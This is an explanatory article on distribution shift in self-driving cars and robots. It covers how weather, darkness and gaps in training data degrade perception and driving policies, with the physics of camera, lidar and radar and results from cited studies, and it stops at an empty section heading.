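# Distribution shift in physical deployment: weather, lighting, objects and human behaviour outside the training data

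## What distribution shift is in a car or a robot

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which the model is used. It can affect any system that learns from examples. It matters more in a car or a robot than in most software because developers don't control the streets, kitchens and warehouses that the inputs come from, and a wrong output can make a heavy object move the wrong way.

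A car whose vision model learned from pictures of dry streets in daylight may have to drive down a wet street after dark. Oncoming headlights glare, rain leaves streaks across the picture, and drops on the lens distort what lies behind them. *ProvRain* (2025) describes how weak lights, often the main sign of an approaching vehicle at night, can vanish in the clutter. The correct labels for cars, trucks and people are the same as in daylight, but the pixels that show them have changed.

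Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured how such changes affect object detection in real photographs. They trained five object detectors, models that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it, on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on fog, rain, snow and night images from a second dataset, ACDC. They scored the detectors by mAP50, which counts a box as correct if it has the right name and its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box exceeds 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Precision is the share of drawn boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as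 the confidence threshold varies, and mAP50 is the mean of that area over the object classes.

Rain lowered the score by 19 to 35%, depending on the detector, and night lowered it by 50 to 63%. Fog lowered it by at most 3%. The detector that did best in clear weather fell from 0.68 to 0.52 in rain and to 0.32 at night. At night, its score fell by 22% on cars and 91% on trucks, though the night set held only 22 trucks, too few for the truck figure to be reliable.

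This comparison changes more than the weather, since the two datasets come from different cameras and different streets. A simulator largely avoids that problem. *SHIFT*, by Sun, Segu and colleagues, presents a synthetic dataset in which rain, fog and the time of day can vary while everything else keeps the same mix. One of the models tested performed semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score, mIoU, is the IoU between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. After training on clear daytime scenes, the model scored 83.6 on such scenes, 62.4 in fog, 54.6 in rain and 42.8 at night. Since simulated fog also lowered the score considerably, the mild result for real fog may reflect those particular photographs more than fog in general. Both teams scored rain and darkness separately, so neither set of figures covers a wet street at night.

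### Error under two distributions

Each training example pairs an input x, such as a camera image, with the right answer y. These examples follow a distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each pairing. The examples a machine meets in deployment follow another distribution, q(x, y). Both distributions cover pairs because x does not always determine y. For example, a person at the kerb can step into the road in one case and wait in another, even though the two camera images are identical. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also treats answers as probabilistic, to allow for hidden causes and labelling noise.

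A model h has an expected error under each distribution, with ℓ as the penalty for a wrong answer:

err_p(h) = E_p[ℓ(h(x), y)]  and  err_q(h) = E_q[ℓ(h(x), y)]

Training reduces the model's expected error on the training distribution, and a test on held-out images from the same collection estimates that error. The mistakes the model makes on the road depend on its expected error on the deployment distribution.

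Suppose p assigns zero probability to night images, and two models give the same answers on every daylight image, but one is right on every night image and the other is wrong on all of them. The two models have the same error under p, and no amount of daylight test data can distinguish them. If 30% of images on the road are night images, their error rates there differ by 30 percentage points. Even if one test image in a thousand is a night image, the second model's test error is only 0.1 percentage points higher than the first's, a difference few developers would notice, while its error on the road is still 30 points higher.

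Theorists try to bound err_q by err_p plus a measure of the shift, the approach that *General Quantification* takes. In the simplest bound of this type, for penalties between 0 and 1,

err_q(h) ≤ err_p(h) + d(p, q),

where d is the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any one set of examples. If p contains only day and q only night, d equals 1 and the bound permits total failure. It does not predict total failure. The detectors of Mahin and colleagues kept between a third and a half of their score at night without a single night image in training, presumably because outlines and headlamps look partly alike in both. How much carries over is an empirical matter, and err_p alone does not reveal it.

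An input that p never or almost never produces is out-of-distribution, or OOD.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The wet street at night is a case of covariate shift. The inputs change, q(x) ≠ p(x), but the rule from input to answer stays the same, q(y|x) = p(y|x), so a bus is still labelled a bus in the dark. Strictly, p(y|x) has no value for an image that p never produces, so the equality here means that a person labelling the image would apply the same rule as before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained by day and deployed at night. Besides weather, its list of causes includes a camera that blurs, a worn sensor mounting that has begun to vibrate, and a car built for American roads but imported into Britain.

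In label shift, the frequencies of the answers change, q(y) ≠ p(y), but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same, q(x|y) = p(x|y). Some authors call it prior shift. In the Udacity driving data, most steering angles are near zero because most of the driving is straight. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) simulates label shift in this data by removing some of the straight stretches and adding sharp turns. A car would face the same change on moving from a plain to a mountain pass, where bends look the same but are much more common.

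A change in how often sharp bends occur can cause errors even though, unlike darkness, it doesn't change how a bend looks to the camera. Suppose a certain blurred view of the road is four times as common before a sharp bend as before a straight stretch. If 1 stretch in 100 is a sharp bend, the probability of a bend given that view is 4/(4 + 99), or about 4%, and a well-trained model will steer straight. On a mountain pass where 1 stretch in 4 is a sharp bend, the probability given the same view is 4/(4 + 3), or about 57%, so the model's old estimate is far too low.

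Papers define label shift differently. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) holds p(y|x) fixed, but in the mountain pass calculation p(y|x) moves from 4% to 57%. Hodge and colleagues hold p(x|y) fixed, as does *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), and this definition fits the mountain pass. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class of object as label shift, though this is a much harder problem than a change in proportions.

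In concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer than it did in training, so q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks* gives the example of a traffic-light controller whose only input is the number of vehicles in each lane. When the city's traffic patterns change, the same count can lead to very different traffic over the next few minutes. Ten waiting cars may be the end of a rush in one month and the start of one in another, and the best signal timing differs. More data from before the change cannot fix this, because it pairs the same inputs with answers that are now wrong.

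Real deployments mix the three. The American car in Britain meets different vehicles and weather, and a road layout that reverses some of the correct driving decisions. Not every shift harms performance. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared road tests of one version of a driving system in one region across different weeks. A classifier correctly identified which week a scenario came from 53.4% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The weeks differed in things such as temporary roadworks and large vehicles cutting in, but a shift that a classifier can detect does not necessarily change every performance measure by the same amount.

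All of these shifts are natural, meaning that nobody chose the conditions to make the model fail. In an adversarial attack, someone searches for an input that causes a failure, such as a stop sign with a particular pattern of stickers, and may need only a change that a person would overlook. Average error under q describes natural shifts reasonably well because natural conditions have frequencies. A low average gives little protection against an attacker, who can choose the rare inputs on which the model fails.

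### From sensor to movement

The effect of a shift depends on where it enters the machine. *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, divides automated driving into four functions. Sensing gathers information about the surroundings through cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Perception detects and classifies road users, signs and conditions. Planning chooses a route and a response, and control carries out the plan through steering, brakes and accelerator. Engineers commonly add a stage between perception and planning called trajectory prediction, which forecasts where nearby road users will move in the next few seconds.

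On the wet street, the camera records a darker, streaked image. The perception module detects a truck, but its confidence is below the threshold for passing the detection on. The prediction module therefore forecasts no movement for the truck, the planner treats the lane as free, and the controller accurately follows the plan into the lane. Only the camera and the perception module received unusual input. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, identify this loss of information between modules as a weakness of the design. They also note that prediction benchmarks usually supply clean, curated tracks instead of realistic perception output.

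A policy is the learned rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does. An end-to-end system replaces the chain of modules with a single policy that maps sensor data directly to a planned path or control commands. This removes the thresholds between modules and lets training adjust the whole system towards good driving. It also removes the intermediate outputs an engineer would inspect after a failure, such as an explicit forecast of what the truck would do. Wang and colleagues describe a compromise that keeps separate modules but trains them together.

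Robotics has moved in the same direction with the vision-language-action model, or VLA, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The term dates from RT-2, a model that wrote robot actions as text tokens, as Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, recount. In simplified notation the policy is

π(A | I, ℓ, s),

where I stands for the images, ℓ for the instruction, s for the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, and A for a short run of future actions.

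Developers build a VLA by taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further on robot demonstrations. It therefore has two training distributions, a very broad one for what things look like and a far narrower one for how to move. Kadam and Parsa review experiments on the robot model π0.5 that show the difference. Web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. Success in homes the model had never seen depended instead on data from other robots and other environments.

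### The operational design domain

Developers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, or ODD, which is the roads, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions they designed the system for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from the engineering body SAE. An ODD can be very small. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) confines automated valet parking systems to parking areas and caps their speed at 30 km/h.

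Safety claims hold only within the operational design domain (ODD). That includes the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as central to the UN's draft regulation on automated driving. A UN forum adopted the regulation, the first global one for such systems, in June 2026.

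The ODD is a written specification, while the training distribution depends on what the data contain, so a car can meet unfamiliar input without leaving its ODD. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that reads traffic signs in a European car. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, but a rare European sign with only a handful of training photographs is inside it and may still be OOD for the model. The training process can also leave the model unable to read a sign that the data do contain. An ODD that permits both rain and night driving also permits wet streets at night, even if the training set has no pictures of them.

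### Tests and measures

Open-loop tests score a model's outputs on recorded data. In closed-loop tests, run in a simulator or on a road, the outputs affect what the machine encounters next. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) reports an open-loop test of two VLAs as driving planners on 1,040 real night scenes. The planners' collision rates were 4.4 and 9.0 percentage points higher when an artificial blot covered the hazard ahead than when it covered another part of the view. Recordings allow this kind of controlled comparison, but the recorded drivers can't brake or swerve in response to a bad plan. Wang and colleagues stress that on the road, the car's behaviour changes how others move, which changes the car's next input.

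Trajectory prediction is scored by how far a road user's predicted positions are from the actual ones. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over the forecast period, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of that period. When a model predicts several possible paths, minADE and minFDE count only the best one. The miss rate is the share of road users for whom every predicted path ends too far from the actual position, commonly more than 2 metres away.

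The main measure for robot manipulation is the task success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. One training recipe raised the success rate of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA), from 76.5% to 97.1% on the LIBERO benchmark. Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

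## Why training data leave out real conditions

The number of possible road scenes is the product of the number of options for each factor that varies. Suppose a developer describes scenes by six factors, such as weather, light, road type, road surface, traffic density and the kinds of road user present, and gives each factor five levels. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and a seventh factor would make 78,125. Even with only yes-or-no features, *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) counts 2ⁿ classes of driving scenario for n features. The real number is smaller because some features depend on others (a car can't overtake on a road without multiple lanes), but it still grows quickly.

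Even a large dataset may contain few examples of a particular combination of conditions. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study at the chipmaker NVIDIA, used 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. About 9% of it is at night, 5% on snow or ice and 4% on rural roads, and 5.2% consists of turns. If these shares were independent, the dataset would contain 37 hours of night driving on snow or ice, including 90 minutes on rural roads, of which less than five minutes would be turns. The true figures will differ because real conditions are correlated. Snow and ice, for example, are more common in winter, when nights are longer. Still, more than 400,000 km of driving may include only minutes of turning on snowy or icy rural roads at night, which is routine in a northern winter.

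If a model could learn about darkness and snow separately and then cope with both together, its training data would not need to include every combination of conditions. An experiment described below tests whether driving policies can do this.

### Rare events and selective collection

Some events are rare even when a developer defines them broadly. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Xu, Lin and colleagues searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, for unusual and difficult situations such as animals or furniture on the road. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles (0.1%), and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 2,000 miles (0.03% of the total). *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the safety problem of these vehicles to the rarity of such events combined with the many variables in a driving scene.

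Rare examples in a dataset also have less effect on what a model learns, because training reduces average error. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) trained small sidewalk robots to imitate human operators, who mostly drove straight ahead. With an ordinary squared-error penalty, some policies learned to drive straight unless they were about to hit something. The team had to give turns, an ordinary part of navigation, up to ten times more weight in training.

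Engineers usually respond to rare hazards by finding the events that trigger failures, fixing them one at a time and adding them to a catalogue. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that this may be too expensive if the triggering events have a heavy tail, meaning that many different events each occur very rarely. A developer could then fix every known hazard and still have little idea how many remain.

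Some conditions are common in the world but scarce in the data, because fleets collect data where and when they already drive. In the driving data behind *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), 88.8% of the scenes are outdoor urban ones and 65.9% are sunny or cloudy. Night makes up 27.5%, three times its share in the NVIDIA dataset. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a dataset in which 88% of scenarios are from daytime, and therefore classes night driving as a rare case, although night is not rare in the world.

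Storms cause a sharper gap in training data because they can take the cars off the road. Waymo suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and local flooding, as CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). It paused the service again from 23 November, ahead of forecast storms and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The pause was sensible, since city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. But parked cars don't record flooded streets, so unless a company sends staff out to film them, its next model will learn little about such weather.

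### Cleaning and labelling

Developers then discard some of the data they collect. Suomela and colleagues started with about 8,000 hours of robot driving and kept 4,565. They removed stretches in which the robot stood still or a sensor reading was missing. A robot may stand still because its operator has wandered off or because something is blocking the pavement, and the filter removes both cases.

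Automatic labelling has the most trouble with scenes that are already scarce. Naumann and colleagues checked their labels for turns by measuring the angle in two ways. The two measurements rarely disagreed, but when they did, the cause was often an odd or complex road layout. The team inspected these cases by hand and judged the effect on their results to be minor. Waymo's search for rare scenes relied on automatic labels for objects and their movements, so it could have missed anything the labelling software failed to detect. Xu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with scoring. Some standard measures require the position and future path of everything around the car, which is impractical to provide for a flock of birds.

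Simulation can fill some gaps, but it also leaves out conditions that are hard to simulate. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators listed about 80 kinds of rare situation from their own driving experience. They then dropped those that their simulator could not easily reproduce, including snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris, leaving just over 50.

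### Estimating what is missing

A dataset contains some evidence about its own gaps. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 after wartime work with Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

P(new kind) ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. To see why, take one scene out of the dataset and compare it with the rest. It is new to the rest only if its kind occurs nowhere else, so the share of scenes that would have been new is f₁/n. The next scene should be new about as often.

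Suppose a developer sorts a million scenes into kinds and finds 2,000 kinds that occur only once. The estimated chance that the next scene is of a new kind is 2,000/1,000,000, or 0.2%. A car that encounters 100 distinct scenes an hour would encounter a new kind every five hours on average. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would encounter one every 18 seconds.

With this much data, the statistical error is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the expected squared error of the estimate is at most about 0.618/n, whatever the true distribution. For a million scenes, the typical error is therefore at most 0.08 percentage points.

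How well a dataset covers real conditions depends on how finely the developer divides them into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the study of kinds with no examples to kinds with fewer than a chosen number. It tests this approach on recordings from wearable motion sensors. Splitting 14 activities by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement produced 78 kinds. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability fell on kinds with fewer than five examples. The two datasets each held fewer than 1,700 short recordings, so the percentage doesn't apply to cars, but the effect of finer division does. A dataset may cover "rain at night" well as a single kind, yet have large gaps once the developer divides it by road type, traffic and the state of the lens.

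The calculation can also give the amount of data needed to capture a rare category, as *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) does for highway driving. In the simplest version, a category with probability p is absent from n independent scenes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of capturing it requires about 3/p scenes. For a one-in-a-million category, that means three million scenes, or 30,000 hours at 100 scenes an hour, which would probably contain only a few examples.

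All of this assumes that current and future scenes are independent draws from the same distribution. Successive scenes from a single drive show the same street and sky, so a million of them carry less information than a million independent samples. A new city or season changes the distribution. Data from a dry summer contain no snow, so snow adds nothing to f₁ and the estimate doesn't account for winter. Pal and colleagues point out that even when the distribution hasn't changed, and a test for shift correctly finds none, many valid conditions can still lack examples.

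### Changing up to three conditions at once

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (February 2026), Mallak and Maalouf measured how driving policies perform in conditions missing from their training data. They divided the driving environment along five axes: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and other actors (cars or animals). They trained policies in one setting, typically a rural road on a dry summer day with cars, and tested them in settings that differed on one, two or three axes.

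The tests were closed-loop and ran in VISTA, a simulator that re-renders real recordings from the viewpoint of the simulated car. An episode counted as a success if the car completed 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or just under seven seconds, without an event that stopped the run, such as leaving the road. The table gives average drops in success relative to the training setting.

| Change from the training setting | Average drop |
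|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 28.6% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81.0% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22.3% |
| Spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 82.6% |

The effects do not add up. A move to the city and a move to night each cost about 31%, but together they cost slightly less than either alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores some of the edges that darkness hides. A change of season together with nightfall was far worse than the two city figures would lead one to expect. A developer therefore can't test each condition separately and infer the combinations, which brings back the problem of their number. (Robot arms face combined changes too, as a later section describes.)

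Some of these figures may reflect particular recordings more than the conditions. VISTA uses recordings of real drives, so a change from day to night also means a different recording and perhaps a different street. Results were most erratic across seasons, with drops of 9.6% from summer to autumn, 15.2% from summer to spring, and 84.6% from autumn to spring. One autumn policy in the study learned from a single recorded drive, which might explain the 84.6% drop. The small effect of rain applies to the moderate rain in these recordings.

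The design of the policy made a large difference. Averaged over the unfamiliar settings, a simple fully connected network succeeded in 36.9% of episodes and a convolutional network, which detects local patterns, in 40.4%. A vision transformer, which relates patches from across the image, succeeded in 57.2%. Giving a transformer the last 16 frames instead of one lowered its success rate to 49.2%.

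Pretrained visual features helped far more. Mallak and Maalouf took an image encoder already trained on a very large collection of pictures, kept it fixed, and trained only a small transformer on top of it to drive. Success rose to 84.0% with the encoder DINO, 86.4% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2. Without such features, the transformer fell from 100% in its training setting to 63% after one change, 56% after two and 49% after three. With BLIP-2, it scored 89%, 88% and 90% after the same changes. A likely reason is that cities at night were missing only from the driving data, while the encoder had probably been trained on thousands of pictures of them.

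The best encoder, BLIP-2, was also too slow to use. It took about 2.4 seconds per decision, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. DINO took roughly 40 milliseconds and CLIP 67. A success rate of 88.5% is also not high for a task that lasts seven seconds. If episodes were independent, a car with that rate would complete a full minute only about one time in three.

### What more data repairs

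In the same study, switching from spring to summer training data helped more than adding more summer data. Five recorded drives from spring gave 45.4% and five from summer gave 52.4%, a gain of 7 points. Nearly tripling the summer drives to 14 added only 4.8 points, bringing the result to 57.2%. Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 points from going from 5 drives to 14, which overstates the value of quantity because it includes the change of season.

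Training on snow gave mixed results. A policy trained on five winter drives succeeded in 98% of tests that changed one condition from training, compared with 65% for its summer counterpart. However, the two policies faced different tests, because one set varied a snowy day and the other a dry summer day, and the winter tests may have been easier. Across all unfamiliar settings, the winter policy scored 50.9%, slightly below the summer policy.

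Adding a missing condition to the training data gave clearer gains. With BLIP-2 features, a policy trained only on rural summer days had a success rate of 80.7% on rainy urban roads. Adding rural nights left this almost unchanged at 78.7%, and adding dry urban days as well raised it to 93.1%. The broader training lowered success on snowy rural roads from 99.1% to 94.1%.

Studies with far more data also find that quantity alone brings diminishing returns. Naumann and colleagues trained a simple driving model on sets from 16 to 8,192 hours and fitted its final displacement error (FDE) with a curve of the form

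error = ε + βxᶜ,

where x is the number of hours, c is negative, and ε is the error that would remain with unlimited data. By this fit, a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. The fitted ε lies only 6 or 7% below the error already reached. A larger model matched that error with about 3,000 hours, so part of the limit was the model's size. In closed-loop highway tests, though, the distance between failures stopped improving after 256 hours of data, at around 1 km, and larger planning networks did not help. The team blames this partly on situations that the car's own errors create, a problem that has its own section below.

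Collecting data in new places reduces failures more than collecting more hours in the same places. Suomela and colleagues trained 21 policies on different subsets of their robot data and tested them on pavements in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, at least 95 km from any training location. Doubling the number of training locations cut failures by about 15%, while additional hours made almost no difference beyond about two hours per location. At 15% per doubling, halving the failures would take about 20 times as many locations. Adding 25 hours of data from each test site also nearly doubled the average distance to the first failure, from 64 to 123 metres.

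The evidence on diversity is more limited for cars. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, compared models trained on equal amounts of data from one driving dataset or from two, and found that using both lowered prediction error by 16.5% on scenes from Miami and Austin. But the second dataset came from those same cities, so the mixed model had trained on data from the test locations. The error was also measured in each model's own internal representation, and it is unclear what it implies for driving.

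In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) started with 1,000 ten-second clips from Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore and Las Vegas. They used small trial runs to estimate how quickly extra clips from each city would stop helping. Boston and Singapore helped most at first, Pittsburgh went on helping for longer, and Las Vegas added least. Choosing each new clip by its expected benefit achieved the same driving score as random selection with over 80% fewer clips. The score combines progress, comfort and compliance with driving rules. A 2024 study cited in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones.

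Targeted collection works only on gaps that someone has identified, and a model's uncertainty may be a poor guide to them. Dimlioglu and colleagues also tried adding the clips the model was least certain about. After 4,000 clips, this approach scored 73.5, compared with 80.4 for random selection and 84.3 for their own method.

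## How weather and light change what sensors record

Bad weather can make sensor data look unlike the training data, and it can also destroy information. Training on more varied data can fix the first problem, but no training can enable a model to detect a pedestrian who left no trace in the image.

### Cameras

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light out of its path to the camera. They also scatter light from the rest of the scene into the lens, which lays a grey veil over the picture. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, added fog to images from a driving simulator with the standard model of this effect, Koschmieder's law:

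I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here, I is the brightness that a pixel records and J is the brightness it would record in clear air. A is the brightness of the fog itself, and d is the distance to the object in metres. The extinction coefficient β is the rate per metre at which fog removes light. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that gets through.

If β is 0.06 per metre and a person stands in front of a wall 50 metres away, then t = exp(−3), or about 0.05. The veil A(1 − t) adds equally to the person and the wall, so the difference between them shrinks to 5% of its clear-air value. A coat that was 100 brightness levels darker than the wall, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, is now 5 levels darker. At 25 metres it would still be 22 levels darker. By convention, visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so this fog has a visibility of 50 metres.

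In fog, a detector's most likely error is to miss an object, but much of the loss in accuracy comes from a lack of foggy images in its training. Panwar and colleagues trained a detector on clear images and tested it on the same simulated scenes with and without fog. Its accuracy (mAP50) fell from 0.69 in clear air to 0.27 at 50 metres' visibility. A detector trained on images with the same fog scored 0.65, so the foggy images still contained most of the information needed to detect objects. Removing the fog with software before detection recovered at most half of the lost accuracy. However, the simulated images may preserve more detail than real ones, because noise in a real camera can hide a difference of a few brightness levels.

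Camera images are noisiest at night. A pixel counts photons, which arrive at random, so if it receives N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. That is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons but 10% at 100, where a coat 5% darker than its background is hard to distinguish from it in a single pixel. Averaging over many pixels reduces the noise, so a large nearby car may remain detectable when a distant cyclist does not. Brightening the picture amplifies the noise along with the signal, and a longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves.

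Glare can saturate a camera's pixels, which erases detail in the brightest parts of the picture. Suppose a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons, the road produces 5,000 and the sky around a low sun would produce 500,000. The sky and a bright traffic light in front of it may both record the maximum, making the light indistinguishable from the sky. An exposure a hundred times shorter brings the sky down to 5,000 electrons but leaves the road with only 50, where the noise is 14% of the signal. Many car cameras therefore combine several exposures, but light that scatters inside the lens can still wash out other parts of the picture.

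Rain and snow also leave drops on the lens, and snow on the ground makes the road and the pavement look alike.

### Lidar

Lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates distance from the time each reflection takes to return. Darkness hardly affects it because it supplies its own light. Fog, however, weakens that light on the way out and again on the way back, so the share that survives is exp(−2βd). In the same fog and over the same 50 metres, the surviving share is exp(−6), or about 0.25%, on top of the ordinary weakening with distance. In the densest fog that Panwar and colleagues simulated, the lidar returned essentially nothing from beyond about 36 metres.

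Fog close to the sensor also reflects some of each pulse straight back. This backscatter can be stronger than the reflection from a car farther away. Most lidars report only the two or three strongest peaks in the returning light, so the car's reflection may never reach the perception software. If the lidar reports the fog's reflection instead, it produces a point at the wrong distance, and enough of these points together can look like an obstacle. Snowflakes produce similar but more scattered false points, and they block some of the pulses that would have reached real objects.

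In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the returning signal lidars discard in fog. Their sensor saved the whole signal, and they recorded 7,527 frames of parked vehicles 10 to 20 metres away, behind clouds from a fog machine. In the hardest recordings, where reflections from the vehicles had fallen below 40% of their clear-air strength, the vehicle's reflection was among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9% of the rays aimed at it, compared with 65.8% in moderate fog. Some of the reflections outside the top three are still present in the full signal, so better processing could recover them. These percentages come from small artificial clouds in one parking area and may differ in a natural fog bank.

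Mud or ice on a lidar's window can block its laser (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*). The lidar may then lose one sector of its view while the rest looks normal.

### Radar

Fog droplets are between 1 and 40 micrometres across. They scatter lidar light strongly because its wavelength, about 1 micrometre, is similar to their size. Car radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, at least a hundred times the width of the droplets, so fog hardly disturbs them. Panwar and colleagues therefore left their simulated radar data unchanged in fog. Radar also works in the dark and measures speed directly.

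Radar's weakness is its low resolution. The test car in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) had a radar that could separate directions about 1 degree apart. At 100 metres, 1 degree spans 1.7 metres, roughly the width of a car, while one pixel of the test car's camera spans about 4 centimetres. A pedestrian beside a parked van can therefore merge with the van in the radar data.

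Radar also records objects where there are none, which Possenti and colleagues call ghost targets. This happens when a wave bounces off a barrier on its way back, so it travels further and arrives from another direction. The researchers also note that water or dirt on the radar's cover weakens the signal, so bad weather can affect radar even though fog in the air does not.

### Measurements in real weather

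The most widely used real photographs for this purpose come from *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), the dataset on which Mahin and colleagues tested their object detectors. It contains 4,006 images taken on drives around Switzerland, about a quarter each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, and pairs each with a photograph of the same scene in clear daylight. Annotators spent 3.3 hours per image assigning a class to every pixel, using the clear photograph to label regions they couldn't identify in the other.

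The table gives mIoU scores out of 100 for segmentation models. In both "clear only" rows, the driving images used for training came from Cityscapes, a dataset of daytime streets in good weather.

| Model and driving data | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, clear only (2021) | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| HRNet, trained on ACDC (2021) | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| SIFR, clear only (2026) | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 |

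HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes itself, so in 2021 a clear-trained model lost about half its score when the weather changed and three quarters at night. The SIFR results come from *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, published in October 2026. In five years, the best clear-trained models have come close to an older model trained on bad weather, and have passed it in fog. SIFR relies on two frozen image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, whose training photographs probably included fog and snow, so "clear only" describes only its driving data.

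Night is still the worst condition. Missing information is at least part of the reason, since HRNet also did worst at night after training on night images. Sakaridis and colleagues also trained a separate model for each condition and found different weaknesses in each. Scores for people, riders and bicycles, which are often small in the picture, were lowest in fog, while scores for road and pavement were lowest in snow. Each ACDC recording contains only one adverse condition, so combinations remain untested.

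Bijelic and colleagues compared sensors on the same drives, which covered 10,000 km in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland during February and December 2019. They labelled about 1,000 frames in dense fog, defined as visibility below 100 metres. All the detectors in the table were trained only on clear-weather data. The scores are average precision for cars in the easiest of three difficulty classes.

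| Input | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 84.3 |
| Lidar | 73.5 | 68.4 | 29.0 | 67.5 |
| Radar | 10.3 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 12.9 |
| All sensors, simple fusion | 87.7 | 88.3 | 74.1 | 85.5 |
| All sensors, adaptive fusion | 89.8 | 90.5 | 87.7 | 89.0 |

Lidar lost more than half its score in dense fog, as expected from the physics. The camera's score held steady, which is more surprising because Panwar and colleagues' camera detector lost 61% in fog. But the real foggy scenes were different from the clear-weather ones, and Bijelic and colleagues warn that bad weather can bring lighter traffic and wider gaps between cars, which makes detection easier. The easy class also consists of large, unobstructed cars, most of them close, whereas the simulated test counted vehicles up to 100 metres away. The camera result is therefore good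 evidence about nearby cars but little evidence about distant ones.

A weather label alone gives a poor idea of what a camera recorded. *RAF* (2026) re-sorted the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a real-world dataset with camera, lidar and radar, by how much of the camera image the weather hid. The image was clear in 21 sequences and partly hidden in 28. In the other nine, snow, rain or fog covered the whole image and no object was visible.

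### The same road in different weather

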